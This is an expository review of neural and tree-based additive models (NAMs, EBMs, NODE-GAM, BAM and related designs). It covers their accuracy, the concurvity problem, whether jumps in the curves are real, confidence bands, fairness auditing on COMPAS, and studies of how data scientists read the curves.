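ProtoNAM is slightly more accurate than NAM and needs no extra plots, although its curves are more jagged. The version with pairs is harder to judge. It uses one shared network for all the pairs and has no separate single-feature curves, so an analyst has to extract them from the heatmaps. For house prices, it reduced the error by 21% with 28 heatmaps. For the intensive-care database MIMIC-III, which has 57 features, it has up to 1,596 heatmaps, but the AUC rose only from 0.814 to 0.820, which is no more than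 the variation between folds.

Neither design is clearly more accurate than other strict GAMs. Neural basis models, which share a network between features to reduce computation, beat NODE-GAM on seven of eight datasets in the designers' own test, but *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* describes that lead as marginal.

### Choosing terms during training

When a dataset has thousands of features, even one curve per feature is too many to read. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues fix the number of curves and heatmaps in advance and select the features for each one during training. Each network's input starts as a weighted average of all the features. As in NODE-GAM, the weights concentrate over the first 4,000 steps until only one feature remains, or two for a heatmap. Training then continues with the selection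 fixed.

The method was tested on six classification datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. The table shows the share of test cases that each model classified correctly. The EBM can't use feature pairs when there are more than two classes, so it has no result on the first three datasets.

| Dataset (features) | NAM, 50 curves and 50 pairs | NAM, 500 and 500 | Basis model, 500 and 500 | EBM with pairs | NODE-GAM with pairs | Logistic regression | Best black box |
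|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activities (561) | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.986 | – | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Spoken letters (617) | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.960 | – | 0.888 | 0.958 | 0.966 |
| Clothing images (784) | 0.863 | 0.895 | 0.893 | – | 0.882 | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Epsilon (2,000) | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| Guillermo (4,296) | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.720 | 0.820 |
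| Gisette (5,000) | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.973 |

On every dataset, one of the two large selection models did better than both the EBM and NODE-GAM, but which one varies by dataset, and the lead over NODE-GAM on Epsilon is only 0.0005. Logistic regression, which is older and far simpler, beat every other model on Epsilon and Gisette. The competing designs all date from 2022 or earlier.

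The large models have up to 1,000 plots, which nobody is likely to read in full. The number may be smaller in practice, because several networks can use the same feature and an analyst can merge their curves. Many of the plots would still mean little. In the clothing data, for example, each feature is the brightness of one pixel.

The smaller models are more promising for readability. On Guillermo, a NAM with 50 curves and 50 heatmaps was more accurate than both the EBM and NODE-GAM, although the data have more than nine million possible feature pairs. On most of the other datasets, cutting the number of terms this far noticeably lowered accuracy.

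Selecting features during training usually works better than selecting them beforehand. Kishimoto and colleagues also trained NAMs on the 50 features that individually carried the most information about the outcome. On the spoken letters, these NAMs had an accuracy of 0.747, compared with 0.926 for selection during training, probably because scoring features one at a time can pick many near-duplicates. The Guillermo dataset was the exception, with 0.768 for selection beforehand and 0.755 for selection during training. The researchers say the advantages of their method fade with fewer than 100 features, so it is of little use for a typical medical or credit table.

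Other methods narrow the search for interacting pairs. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* first screens for features that have a detectable effect on the outcome, then considers only pairs of those. If 20 of 500 features pass, 190 of the 124,750 possible pairs remain. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses large pretrained models to find the pairs.

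### Fifteen simple shapes

Even a single heatmap can be hard to interpret if it has irregular patches. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that a model is auditable only if people can compare each part with what they know about the subject. The bivariate additive model (BAM) therefore restricts every heatmap to one smooth hill or valley, which a reader can describe in a sentence.

Each hill or valley needs only eight numbers: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle, and four widths, because the slopes can differ on each side. Its contribution is

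f = a · exp(−(d1² + d2²)/2)

where a is the height and d1 and d2 are the distances from the centre along the two axes, measured in widths. The contribution is a at the centre, about 0.61a at a distance of one width and 0.14a at two. A model with 15 components has 121 numbers including the constant, compared with 6,401 for a single NAM curve. Training selects the two features for each component in the same way as NODE-GAM. Because the result depends on the starting point, Koike trains ten times and keeps the model with the lowest training error.

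Koike shows a model of survival on the Titanic with three components. One raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, another lowers it for adults in the lower class, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the constant is −0.010 and the contributions are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. These four numbers add up to −1.92 in log-odds, or a 13% chance of survival. This is probably the easiest model in this section to check by hand.

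Koike's main test used 15 components and six datasets. On four of the datasets, BAM was less accurate than an EBM without pairs. On house prices, for example, its error was 0.589 and the EBM's was 0.550. On diabetes, its AUC of 0.824 was no better than logistic regression's 0.825. Koike calls BAM's accuracy comparable to standard GAMs, which is fair for the yes-or-no outcomes but a little generous for house prices.

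The design did best on the bike rental data. An EBM had an error of 99.8 with 13 curves alone and 49.4 with its default of five pairs per feature, which adds 65 heatmaps. BAM's error was 66.0 with 15 plots, so it achieved about two-thirds of that improvement with a fifth as many plots as the larger EBM. A few simple interactions evidently account for most of what single-feature curves miss in these data.

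BAM uses few plots, but it does not separate main effects from interactions, so the effect of passenger class in the Titanic model is spread over two components. Where hills overlap, part of one hill's contribution could also shift to another without changing the predictions much, a problem Koike leaves to future work. BAM is therefore better suited to checking a few rules than to reading off the effect of one feature.

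Koike also tested NODE-GAM independently. With pairs, NODE-GAM had a higher error than the EBM on all three numerical outcomes, including 57.6 against 49.4 on the bike data. Koike did not tune either model and removed NODE-GAM's default preprocessing, so the result reflects how NODE-GAM performs without tuning more than how well it could perform.

### Several networks for each feature

Neural additive experts relax additivity. Each feature has several small networks (usually four) called experts. A gate takes all the features as input and gives each expert a weight, and the weights for one feature add up to 1. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, and the model adds up the contributions as usual.

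Suppose age has two experts, which return +1.2 and −0.4 for a patient aged 70. If the gate assigns the experts weights of 0.75 and 0.25 based on the patient's other features, age contributes 0.8. For another 70-year-old, the weights might be 0.25 and 0.75, so age would contribute nothing. In a GAM, age would contribute the same amount for both patients.

A penalty controls how far the model can depart from a GAM. It equals λ times the average squared difference between each expert's output and the mean for that feature. In the example, the mean is 0.4 and each expert is 0.8 away from it, so the average squared difference is 0.64. A larger λ pushes the experts' outputs closer together. Once they are identical, the gate has no effect and the model is a GAM. With λ = 0, there is no penalty and the model can behave much like a black box.

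Xiong and colleagues measured this on the house-price data. Their additivity score is the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that depends on that feature's own value, averaged over the features, so a GAM scores 1.

| λ | Additivity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

Forcing the model to be a GAM makes it slightly less accurate than an ordinary NAM, so its advantage over NAM comes from the interactions. The most useful setting for a reader may be λ = 10, which keeps about half of that gain while a feature's own value still explains 90% of its contribution. Xiong and colleagues use λ = 0.1 for their main results. At that setting, the model's AUC was within 0.003 of the best black box on four binary classification datasets. For predicting songs' release years, its mean squared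 error was 78.7, compared with 85.3 for NAM and 76.2 for NODE.

The plot for a feature is a band instead of a curve. Its edges are the highest and lowest expert outputs at each value, and dots show the contributions for actual cases. In one simulation, the outcome followed a wave over x1 that turned upside down when x2 changed sign. A NAM's curve for x1 was nearly a straight line because the two waves cancelled out, while the edges of the band traced both waves. The feature's contribution always stays within the band, even for a new case, because a weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values being averaged. Xiong and colleagues point out that adding up the extremes of an EBM's heatmaps gives a much looser band.

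However, a reader can no longer work out a prediction from the plots. A narrow band shows a feature's contribution almost exactly, but where the band is wide, as for longitudes between 119°W and 120°W in the housing model, the reader needs the gate to know which part of the band applies.

The division of credit between features can also be arbitrary. Xiong and colleagues prove that with enough experts the model can approximate any GA2M. Their construction also works for the product x1·x2. Two experts for x1 return 5·x1 and −5·x1, and the gate sets their weights based on x2. If x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, the experts return 15 and −15, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the correct product, 6. But the whole product then counts as the contribution of x1. Experts for x2 could produce the same predictions while giving x2 all the credit.

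Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature, in contrast to the many heatmaps of a GA2M, but their count leaves out the gate. A model with 20 features and four experts each has 80 expert curves. Its gate also has a function from every feature to every feature's experts, which makes 400 functions with four outputs each, or 1,600 more curves. A GA2M with every possible pair has 210 plots, and a reader can add up their values. On the house prices, ProtoNAM with pairs was also more accurate than the model with experts, with an error of 0.438 against 0.451, so matching a black box there did not require giving up a readable sum.

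## Do the curves show real patterns, or accidents of training?

Agarwal and colleagues guarantee that the graphs show exactly what the model computes, which is true of any additive model, since its predictions are a sum of curves. But a bump in a graph may not reflect a real pattern among patients or houses. You often can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it does, because models with contradictory curves can predict equally well.

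### The same predictions from different curves

Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same value, so x1 = x2, and the outcome equals that value. One model learns f1(x1) = x1 and a flat f2. Another learns f1(x1) = 2·x1 and f2(x2) = −x2. Both predict every row perfectly, and each set of graphs shows exactly what its model computes. But a reader would conclude from the first set that x2 has no effect, and from the second that raising x2 lowers the outcome. Centring the curves doesn't remove this disagreement. The models' predictions differ only when x1 and x2 differ. For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 5, but a test set from the same source contains no such case.

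This problem is called concurvity: other features' curves can reproduce one feature's curve, or nearly reproduce it, so credit can move between them. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant c and functions g1 to gp, not all zero, for which

c + g1(x1) + ... + gp(xp) = 0

in every row. In the example, c = 0, g1(x1) = x1 and g2(x2) = −x2. Adding any multiple of these functions to a model's curves leaves its predictions unchanged. In real tables the sum is usually only close to zero. The data then favour one set of curves, but so weakly that noise or the random starting weights can decide which set the model learns.

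Checking the correlations between the raw features isn't enough to rule out a NAM splitting one effect between two curves. Siems and colleagues drew x1 from a normal distribution centred on zero, set x2 to the absolute value of x1, and used x2 as the outcome. The two features are uncorrelated, but a NAM can predict the outcome from x2 directly or from a V-shaped curve over x1. Their NAM used both, and the contributions of the two features had a correlation of 0.92.

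NeuralProphet, a forecasting model, is a more practical example. It adds a daily cycle to a weekly one and builds each from waves. A wave that repeats seven times a week is also a daily wave, so a weekly cycle with seven or more waves can include part of the daily pattern. The default settings, six waves for the day and three for the week, avoid this overlap but fitted Siems and colleagues' data poorly. With 400 waves for each cycle, the fit was almost exact, but the two cycles contained rapid swings that cancelled each other out.

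The same thing happens with ordinary tabular data. Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs that differed only in their random starting weights on the California house-price data. The importance of strongly correlated features, such as longitude and latitude, varied from run to run. The contributions of two other features, population and number of households, largely cancelled out. Someone who trained a single NAM would see two substantial curves and no sign that they largely offset each other.

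### Equally accurate, but contradictory

The choice of training algorithm also affects the curves. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), who include the three designers of NODE-GAM, compared GAM algorithms on ten datasets of 457 to 284,807 rows. All had yes-or-no outcomes, including criminal reoffending, income, card fraud and hospital deaths. The researchers tuned each algorithm and repeated the training on five random splits.

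Besides splines and the EBM, they tested boosted stumps (trees with a single split) and FLAM, which fits step functions and penalises the size of the steps. They also built a greedy EBM, which always picks the feature that reduces the error most instead of taking the features in turn, so it relies on fewer features. The table shows three of their measures, averaged over datasets.

| Algorithm | AUC | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity |
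|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Boosted stumps | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Greedy EBM | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

The first four algorithms are almost equally accurate, but their curves can conflict. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the greedy EBM showed almost no effect of race, while the spline model showed a strong one. FLAM's curve for length of stay was flat, but the spline's rose steeply. The three models' AUCs were between 0.742 and 0.745, with standard deviations of at least 0.015, so accuracy is no reason to trust one over another.

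The greedy EBM's predictions may still be racially biased even though its race curve is flat. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can pick up the same pattern through correlated features, such as postcode, so they prefer algorithms whose models rely on many features. Their density measure starts with only the constant, adds the curves back one at a time, best first, and records how quickly the error falls. A score near 0 means that a few features account for all of the fall, and a score near 50 means that it is spread evenly across the features.

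They also argue that sparse models miss patterns in rare groups. On COMPAS, the greedy EBM's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. On the Adult income data, it was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for people in the "other" racial category. The COMPAS result is weak evidence, because the dataset has only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy model did better for the 11 Native Americans. The Adult groups are larger (271 people in "other"), but the greedy model was worse for every group. The argument still seems sound, because a feature that matters only to a small group does little to reduce the average error, so an algorithm that ranks features by average error will tend to skip it.

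### Which curves are closest to the truth?

The true curves are unknown for real data, so Chang and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways. The first used the real data. They trained each algorithm five times on random halves of the training rows and averaged the predictions. Averaging removes much of the variation between runs, so the remaining error mostly reflects patterns the algorithm systematically misses, plus noise in the outcomes. Boosted stumps did best, followed by FLAM.

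For the other measure, they kept the real features but generated new outcomes from a GAM they had fitted, so that they knew the true curves. They did this with five kinds of GAM and scored each algorithm by its worst result, on a scale where the best algorithm on a dataset gets 100 and the worst gets 0. Each algorithm tended to recover the true curves best when it had generated them itself. Splines recovered spline curves well and step functions badly, and FLAM did the reverse. The fitted curves can therefore depend as much on the algorithm's bias towards certain shapes as on the data.

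Chang and colleagues ranked the algorithms on six properties and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. The EBM came first with 12.5, just ahead of boosted stumps with 13. FLAM had 17, splines 22 and logistic regression 25.5. They conclude that tree-based GAMs are the most trustworthy.

The results only partly support this. FLAM, which uses no trees, had the best worst-case fidelity, and the EBM was barely ahead of splines. The EBM's overall lead depends on treating density as desirable and weighting all six properties equally. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, also helped develop the tree-based GAMs that led to the EBM. The study is much stronger evidence that the choice of algorithm shapes the curves than that tree-based models get them right.

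The comparison also predates most neural designs and tested none of them. A NAM with smooth curves may share the faults of splines, and one with ExU units, which make jumps easier to learn, may share the faults of trees, but the comparison can't confirm either.

### Are the jumps real?

Researchers disagree most about sudden jumps. Agarwal and colleagues think many of them are real, and their main evidence is a NAM that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its curve for the PF ratio, a measure of blood oxygenation, dips at 332, as NODE-GAM's does. That value is the average, which was used to fill in missing values, and the patients with missing values were mostly healthier. Agarwal and colleagues suggest looking for such cases where a jump is at the feature's average and moves the risk towards that of healthy patients.

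They attribute other jumps to treatment. Risk rises as systolic blood pressure approaches 175, 200 and 225, then falls slightly just past each value, probably because doctors start treating patients more aggressively at those levels. Risk also falls when bilirubin is above 50 or urea is above 175, which they think is due to dialysis. They can't explain the drop near a bilirubin of 35 or the dip at a CO2 of 37, and recommend investigating both.

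Yang and colleagues, who designed GAMI-Net, see jumps mainly as a weakness of EBMs. In the bank data, the EBM's curve for age fluctuates sharply above 80, while GAMI-Net's does not. They find it hard to explain why a client's chance of opening a deposit should change so much between 80 and 90. In their simulation, the EBM's curves also jump even though the true function is smooth. They expect outliers and noise to make the problem worse.

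A jump that is hard to explain may still be real. The dip at 332 makes sense only after checking how the table handled missing values, and a model limited to smooth curves would have hidden it. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, the spline that missed this dip was also distorted over the whole range from 300 to 600.

Whether a jump is easy to explain is not a good test either, because it is easy to think of something doctors might do at a round number. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth spline model, the tree-based GAMs still showed a jump in the blood-pressure curve at 225 and a drop at 175. These are two of the three supposed treatment thresholds, and the true curve had no sudden change at either. The treatment explanation may still be right, since the NAM has jumps at the same values in the real data, but the jumps alone are weak evidence for it.

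### Telling signal from noise

Overall accuracy can't show whether the jumps are real patterns or accidents of training, because a jump that affects a few dozen patients hardly changes the ranking of thousands. Agarwal and colleagues' jumpy and smooth NAMs had about the same AUC on the intensive-care data.

The number of cases near the jump is more informative. Suppose about 12% of patients die, as in the intensive-care data, and the curve drops by 0.5 in log-odds at some value. With 100 patients just below that value and 100 just above, the standard error of the difference is about 0.44, so the drop could easily be chance. With 2,000 patients on each side, the standard error is about 0.10, and chance is an unlikely explanation. A jump that an analyst noticed while looking through many curves needs stronger evidence, because some large jumps will appear by chance.

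Training on different patients is also a good test. Retraining on the same rows with new random weights is a weaker one, because any noise in those rows remains. If a jump appears at the same value in data from another hospital, noise is an unlikely cause, although both hospitals may share a recording practice that produces the jump. An analyst can also generate outcomes from a smoothed version of the curve, retrain the model several times, and count how often a jump of the same size appears.

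The best evidence comes from outside the curve. For the PF ratio, adding a column that marks missing values and retraining should largely remove the dip. For blood pressure, the hospital's records should show treatment becoming more common at 175, 200 and 225.

The dip at 332 is well supported, though it reflects record-keeping more than lung function. The treatment thresholds are plausible but unconfirmed. The swings above age 80 look more like noise, because a bank probably has few clients that old, but Yang and colleagues don't test this.

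### Ensembles, feature dropout and repeatable training

An ensemble of NAMs can reveal that a curve is unstable, because the members' lines spread apart, but averaging those lines doesn't find the right curve. The average of the two models at the start of this section is f1(x1) = 1.5·x1 and f2(x2) = −0.5·x2, which is as accurate and as arbitrary as either of them. Separate plots for each feature also don't show that the model with the steepest line for x1 has the most negative slope for x2.

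Feature dropout pushes the model to share credit between correlated features. With two identical columns, it favours a curve of about x/2 for each. Agarwal and colleagues don't measure how much this stabilises the curves, and their tuning usually turned feature dropout off. That is not surprising, because they tuned for accuracy, which hardly changes when credit moves between interchangeable features.

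The Gaussian process NAM learns the same curves on every run. For the other neural models in their comparison, Zhang and colleagues had to choose one of several runs to plot. The NAM's curves on their lending data were also so much rougher that the researchers question how interpretable the model was. In their own model, the risk of default stayed low until debts reached about 20% of income and then rose.

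Curves can be the same in every training run and still be wrong. If two columns were identical, the Gaussian process NAM's penalty on squared weights would always split the effect equally between them, even if only one mattered.

### Penalising concurvity

Siems and colleagues tackle concurvity directly, with a penalty on the correlation between the features' contributions:

R = average over all pairs of features of | corr( fi(xi), fj(xj) ) |

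Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ·R, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and R lies between 0 and 1. The reasoning is that uncorrelated contributions can't cancel out, because the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The sum can therefore be constant only if every curve is flat. The penalty works with any GAM trained by backpropagation, but not with ordinary EBMs.

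They tested the penalty on data where the outcome equalled x1 and a second feature, x2, was irrelevant, with 40 random starts for each setting. When the features were independent, the penalty changed almost nothing. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalised NAM usually attributed the outcome to x1, which was correct. When the features were identical, it attributed the outcome to one or the other, depending on the random start.

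The penalty rules out curves that cancel each other but, as the last result shows, doesn't necessarily leave a unique solution. A model that uses only x1 and a model that uses only x2 both have uncorrelated contributions, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. Feature dropout pushes the model towards an equal split instead, so these two remedies for the same problem can produce opposite graphs.

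On the California house prices, the penalty reduced R from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the test RMSE from about 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues describe this as maintaining high accuracy, which slightly overstates the result. Linear regression had an error of 0.728 on this dataset in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, so the penalty removed roughly two-fifths of the NAM's advantage over linear regression. On the Adult data, the contributions were almost uncorrelated even without the penalty, so there was little correlation to remove.

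The curves became more consistent. The penalised NAMs showed small contributions for both population and households, instead of two large ones that cancelled out. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, stayed the same. But for pairs such as longitude and latitude, the importance scores split into two clusters, because some runs favoured one feature and some the other.

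The penalty can also push a model away from the true contributions. If the outcome is x1 + x2 and the features have a correlation of 0.9, their true contributions do too, so the penalty counts against the correct model. Siems and colleagues' test with one irrelevant feature could not reveal this problem. House prices depend on both longitude and latitude, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. A cautious analyst could train without the penalty and still compute R as a warning sign.

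### Bayesian NAMs and their bands

Bouchiat and colleagues add a measure of uncertainty to each curve. Their Bayesian NAM works as follows:

1. Assume before training that every weight is probably near zero. The strength of this assumption is a separate setting for each feature.
2. Train the networks to find the most probable weights given the data. During training, adjust each feature's setting to make the observed data as probable as possible, which flattens the curves of features that don't help.
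3. Approximate the remaining uncertainty about the weights with a normal distribution around the trained values. This is called a Laplace approximation.
4. Convert that into uncertainty about the height of each curve, and draw a band of two standard deviations on either side.

The settings come from the training data, so the method needs no separate validation set. In intensive care, the Bayesian NAM had smoother curves than an ordinary NAM, with wider bands where patients were few. It was also more accurate, raising the AUC from 0.776 to 0.796 on 14,960 patients in the MIMIC-III database and from 0.896 to 0.901 on 27,347 patients in the HiRID database. Bouchiat and colleagues also tested it on 14 public datasets, using a measure that penalises confident mistakes. It beat the ordinary NAM on 13 and tied on the other.

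These gains suggest that some of the ordinary NAM's jumps were noise, but others may have been real, since a method that favours smooth curves can also remove real jumps.

The Bayesian NAM does not solve concurvity either. In the MIMIC-III data, bicarbonate and the anion gap are closely related blood measurements that doctors use to detect metabolic acidosis. Of the two, the model used only the anion gap and gave bicarbonate a flat curve. This makes the model simpler, and an experiment confirmed that the anion gap was enough for prediction. But the flat curve does not mean that bicarbonate is unrelated to the risk of death.

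The bands leave out this kind of ambiguity by design. Bouchiat and colleagues give the example of two unknown numbers that must add up to about 20. If one rises by 3, the other can fall by 3, so each is very uncertain alone even though the sum is well known. They don't want a curve's band to widen just because another curve could shift up or down, so they compute each band with the other curves held fixed. In their example, holding one number fixed makes the range for the other about seven times narrower. Holding the other curves fixed also excludes trade-offs between the shapes of the curves. A narrow band therefore means the curve is well determined if the others are right, and two interchangeable features can both have narrow bands.

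### Confidence intervals for EBMs

The usual way to measure an EBM's uncertainty is the bootstrap, which retrains the model many times on random resamples of the rows. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive intervals from a single model instead. They change the training so that each curve is a running average of trees rather than a sum. After many rounds, the height of a curve at a given point settles at a weighted sum of the training outcomes, r1·y1 + ... + rn·yn. If the noise in each outcome has a standard deviation of σ, a 95% interval for the curve is

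f(x) ± 1.96 · σ · √(r1² + ... + rn²)

For a plain average of n outcomes, every weight is 1/n and the formula reduces to the usual ±1.96·σ/√n. Two of the three versions of the algorithm also need a rescaling factor, because their curves converge to a shrunken height. EBMs sort each feature's values into at most a few hundred bins, so the time needed to compute an interval doesn't grow with the number of rows.

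Fang and colleagues compared this with 250 bootstrap resamples on simulated datasets of 1,000 rows. The table shows results for the whole model's output, not for single curves. Coverage is the share of cases that fell within the intervals, and should be 0.95.

| Features | Method | Coverage | Average width | RMSE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bootstrap EBM | 0.290 | 0.386 | 0.514 | 26.4 |
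| 5 | New method | 0.951 | 2.609 | 0.661 | 3.0 |
| 20 | Bootstrap EBM | 0.511 | 0.801 | 0.583 | 43.1 |
| 20 | New method | 0.948 | 3.901 | 1.004 | 11.6 |

The bootstrap intervals were far too narrow, which is a good reason not to trust a tight bootstrap band around an EBM's prediction. The new intervals had the right coverage but were five to seven times as wide, partly because the model behind them was less accurate. Its error was 29% higher with five features and 72% higher with 20. For single curves, Fang and colleagues report good coverage in a simulation with four features.

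The theory behind the intervals rules out by assumption much of what is in dispute. It assumes that the true curves have a limited slope everywhere, which excludes real jumps. One of the simulated curves included a small step, and overall coverage stayed close to 95%, but that is only weak evidence about the interval at the step itself. The theory also limits how much features can overlap. The fastest version requires their effects to be essentially uncorrelated, while the version in the table only excludes features that are nearly interchangeable.

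The method currently handles only numerical outcomes and single-feature curves. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes and interactions to future work, so the method can't yet produce intervals for an EBM that predicts deaths in intensive care. The Bayesian NAM can produce bands for that task.

### What if someone changes the feature?

Even with unlimited data, features unrelated to each other and narrow bands, a curve would only show how outcomes differ between cases with different values of a feature, not what would happen if someone changed that value. Agarwal and colleagues' intensive-care curves illustrate this limit.

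Their NAM predicts a lower risk of death for patients with AIDS. The doctors they consulted thought this was probably correct, because AIDS is a relatively treatable reason for intensive care, and patients admitted for it are less likely to have something worse. The pattern may be real, but it doesn't mean that AIDS protects anyone. Similarly, if risk falls just above a blood pressure of 175 because doctors begin treatment there, the benefit comes from the treatment, and raising a patient's blood pressure from 174 to 176 would not in itself lower the risk. Typing 332 into the PF ratio column would lower a patient's predicted risk without changing the patient's condition.

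Concurvity makes causal readings even riskier. In the example with two identical columns, lowering x2 would raise the outcome according to one model's graphs and do nothing according to the other's. Choosing between the models requires data in which x1 and x2 vary separately, which an experiment that changes only one of them would provide.

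## Does a sum of curves explain a prediction to people and auditors?

A sum of curves lets people split any prediction exactly into one contribution per feature, and data scientists have read graphs of such curves more accurately than SHAP plots. But they tended to accept what the graphs showed, including errors that researchers had planted in the data. Auditors can easily find and delete a feature's direct effect, though correlated features may still reproduce some of it.

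### Two credit applicants

Agarwal and colleagues use two applicants from the FICO data to show how a NAM splits a predicted credit score into one contribution per feature. One applicant scores high mainly because of a long credit history, averaging 235 months, and using 0% of the available credit limit. The other has a low score, mainly because they have 57 credit agreements and still owe 68% of the original amount on their instalment loans. Either applicant could check the sum by hand and dispute any entry, which Agarwal and colleagues consider a benefit of the design.

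A contribution compares the applicant with the average but does not show how to improve the score. Using 0% of the limit adds a lot to the first applicant's score, but the curve rises slightly until about 10% and then falls, so the model would give this applicant a slightly higher score for using some credit. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs to see the whole curve as well as the list of contributions.

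The low-scoring applicant had also fallen at least 60 days behind on 11 agreements, yet late payments were not among the two main factors. Their lower weight may be justified, or correlated features may have taken over some of their effect (concurvity). The applicant can't tell which from the contributions. The NAM also only approximates FICO's proprietary score, so its contributions may differ from the reasons FICO would give.

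### Can an auditor remove racial bias by deleting a curve?

COMPAS is a proprietary score that informs bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM to predict reoffending, using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016. The model's race curve was higher for Black defendants than for white or Asian defendants. Agarwal and colleagues propose correcting this by setting the curve to zero after training. They expect the AUC to fall, because race helps to predict the recorded outcomes, but think the model may be fairer for bail decisions.

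Agarwal and colleagues advise against removing race from the data before training, because correlated features would then absorb its effect and make it harder to find. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.4 for Black defendants and by 0.3 for anyone with a prior arrest. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of Black and white defendants, and that 70% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a prior arrest. The average gap between the groups is then 0.4 + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.52.

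- If the analyst trains with race and then deletes its effect, a prior arrest still adds 0.3, and the gap falls to 0.12.
- If the analyst trains without race, a prior arrest also serves as a sign of race. Its effect rises to 0.46, and the gap is about 0.18.

Agarwal and colleagues are therefore right about the order, but neither method removes the whole gap. Whether the remaining 0.12 is unfair depends on what an arrest record measures. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, deleting the race curve leaves that bias in place.

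The example also assumes that the race curve contains the whole direct effect of race. This may not be true of the actual model, because Agarwal and colleagues trained it with feature dropout, which can shift part of that effect to correlated features. The dropout rate was only 5%, so the shift may be small, but they do not measure it. They also report no accuracy or fairness figures for the model with the race curve deleted. An auditor would need both, including average predictions and error rates for each group.

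Chang, Tan and colleagues found that equally accurate GAMs can show a strong effect of race or almost none, depending on the algorithm used to fit them. Deleting a nearly flat race curve barely changes the model's predictions.

A single curve for everyone can also hide differences between groups from an auditor. When Agarwal and colleagues gave men and women separate curves, the men's race curve resembled the combined one, unsurprisingly, since men make up 81% of the data. The women's curve was lower than the men's for Black defendants and higher for white and Hispanic defendants.

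Experts can also redraw part of a curve instead of deleting it. *GAM Changer* (2021) introduced an interactive tool for this, designed with feedback from data scientists and doctors. An edit applies to every future case but leaves the other curves unchanged, so a correlated feature keeps any share of the edited feature's effect that it had absorbed.

### What do people do with the curves?

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, observed 12 professional data scientists using an interactive viewer for GAMs. The viewer shows the curves next to a chart that stacks the contributions to a single prediction. In 90-minute sessions, each participant explored two models of subjects such as house prices and heart disease, and answered about ten questions on each model. All 12 answered the questions successfully, although they were new to GAMs.

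Participants with little machine-learning experience preferred the charts of single predictions, while those with more experience made more use of the curves. One participant noticed that many small contributions could add up to a large part of a prediction. The common habit of looking only at the top few features, as in the credit example, can therefore be misleading.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that GAMs are easier to understand than other models. Hohman and colleagues also noticed that participants were eager to find reasons for what the graphs showed without first asking whether it was correct.

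Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* by planting errors in the Adult income data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. The jump is the same kind of artefact as the dip at 332 in the intensive-care curves. They gave 11 data scientists a model, graphs and questions. Six participants used an EBM from InterpretML, and five used SHAP with LightGBM, a black-box model made of boosted trees.

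Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. Three noticed that two columns held the same information about education, which can make each look less important than it is. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six planted problems but rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One EBM user said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

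The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, again assigning each to the EBM or to SHAP. About half saw graphs with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. EBM users answered factual questions about the graphs more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. These results favour GAMs, although the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the plots' design.

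However, few participants in either group could accurately describe what the graphs showed. About two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, and the wrong names did not significantly change these ratings. Three of the researchers had helped create InterpretML, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems. More experienced participants were less inclined to deploy a model with nonsensical explanations, which suggests that training could help.

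Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, asked whether different people need different graphs. They trained 92 similarly accurate EBMs on bike-rental data, varying the number of features and interactions and the level of detail. They then had 108 people with management experience play managers of a bike-rental company and rate how helpful various models were. An algorithm used the ratings to choose a final model for each of 53 participants, while the other 55 got one at random. Everyone wrote five business insights based on their final model.

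The 53 participants ended up with 44 different models. Rosenberger and colleagues take this as evidence of individual needs, but it is weak evidence on its own, because random assignment would have produced about 40 different models on average. The researchers also found that people rated particular settings more consistently than a coin toss would, but a handful of random ratings can easily look consistent.

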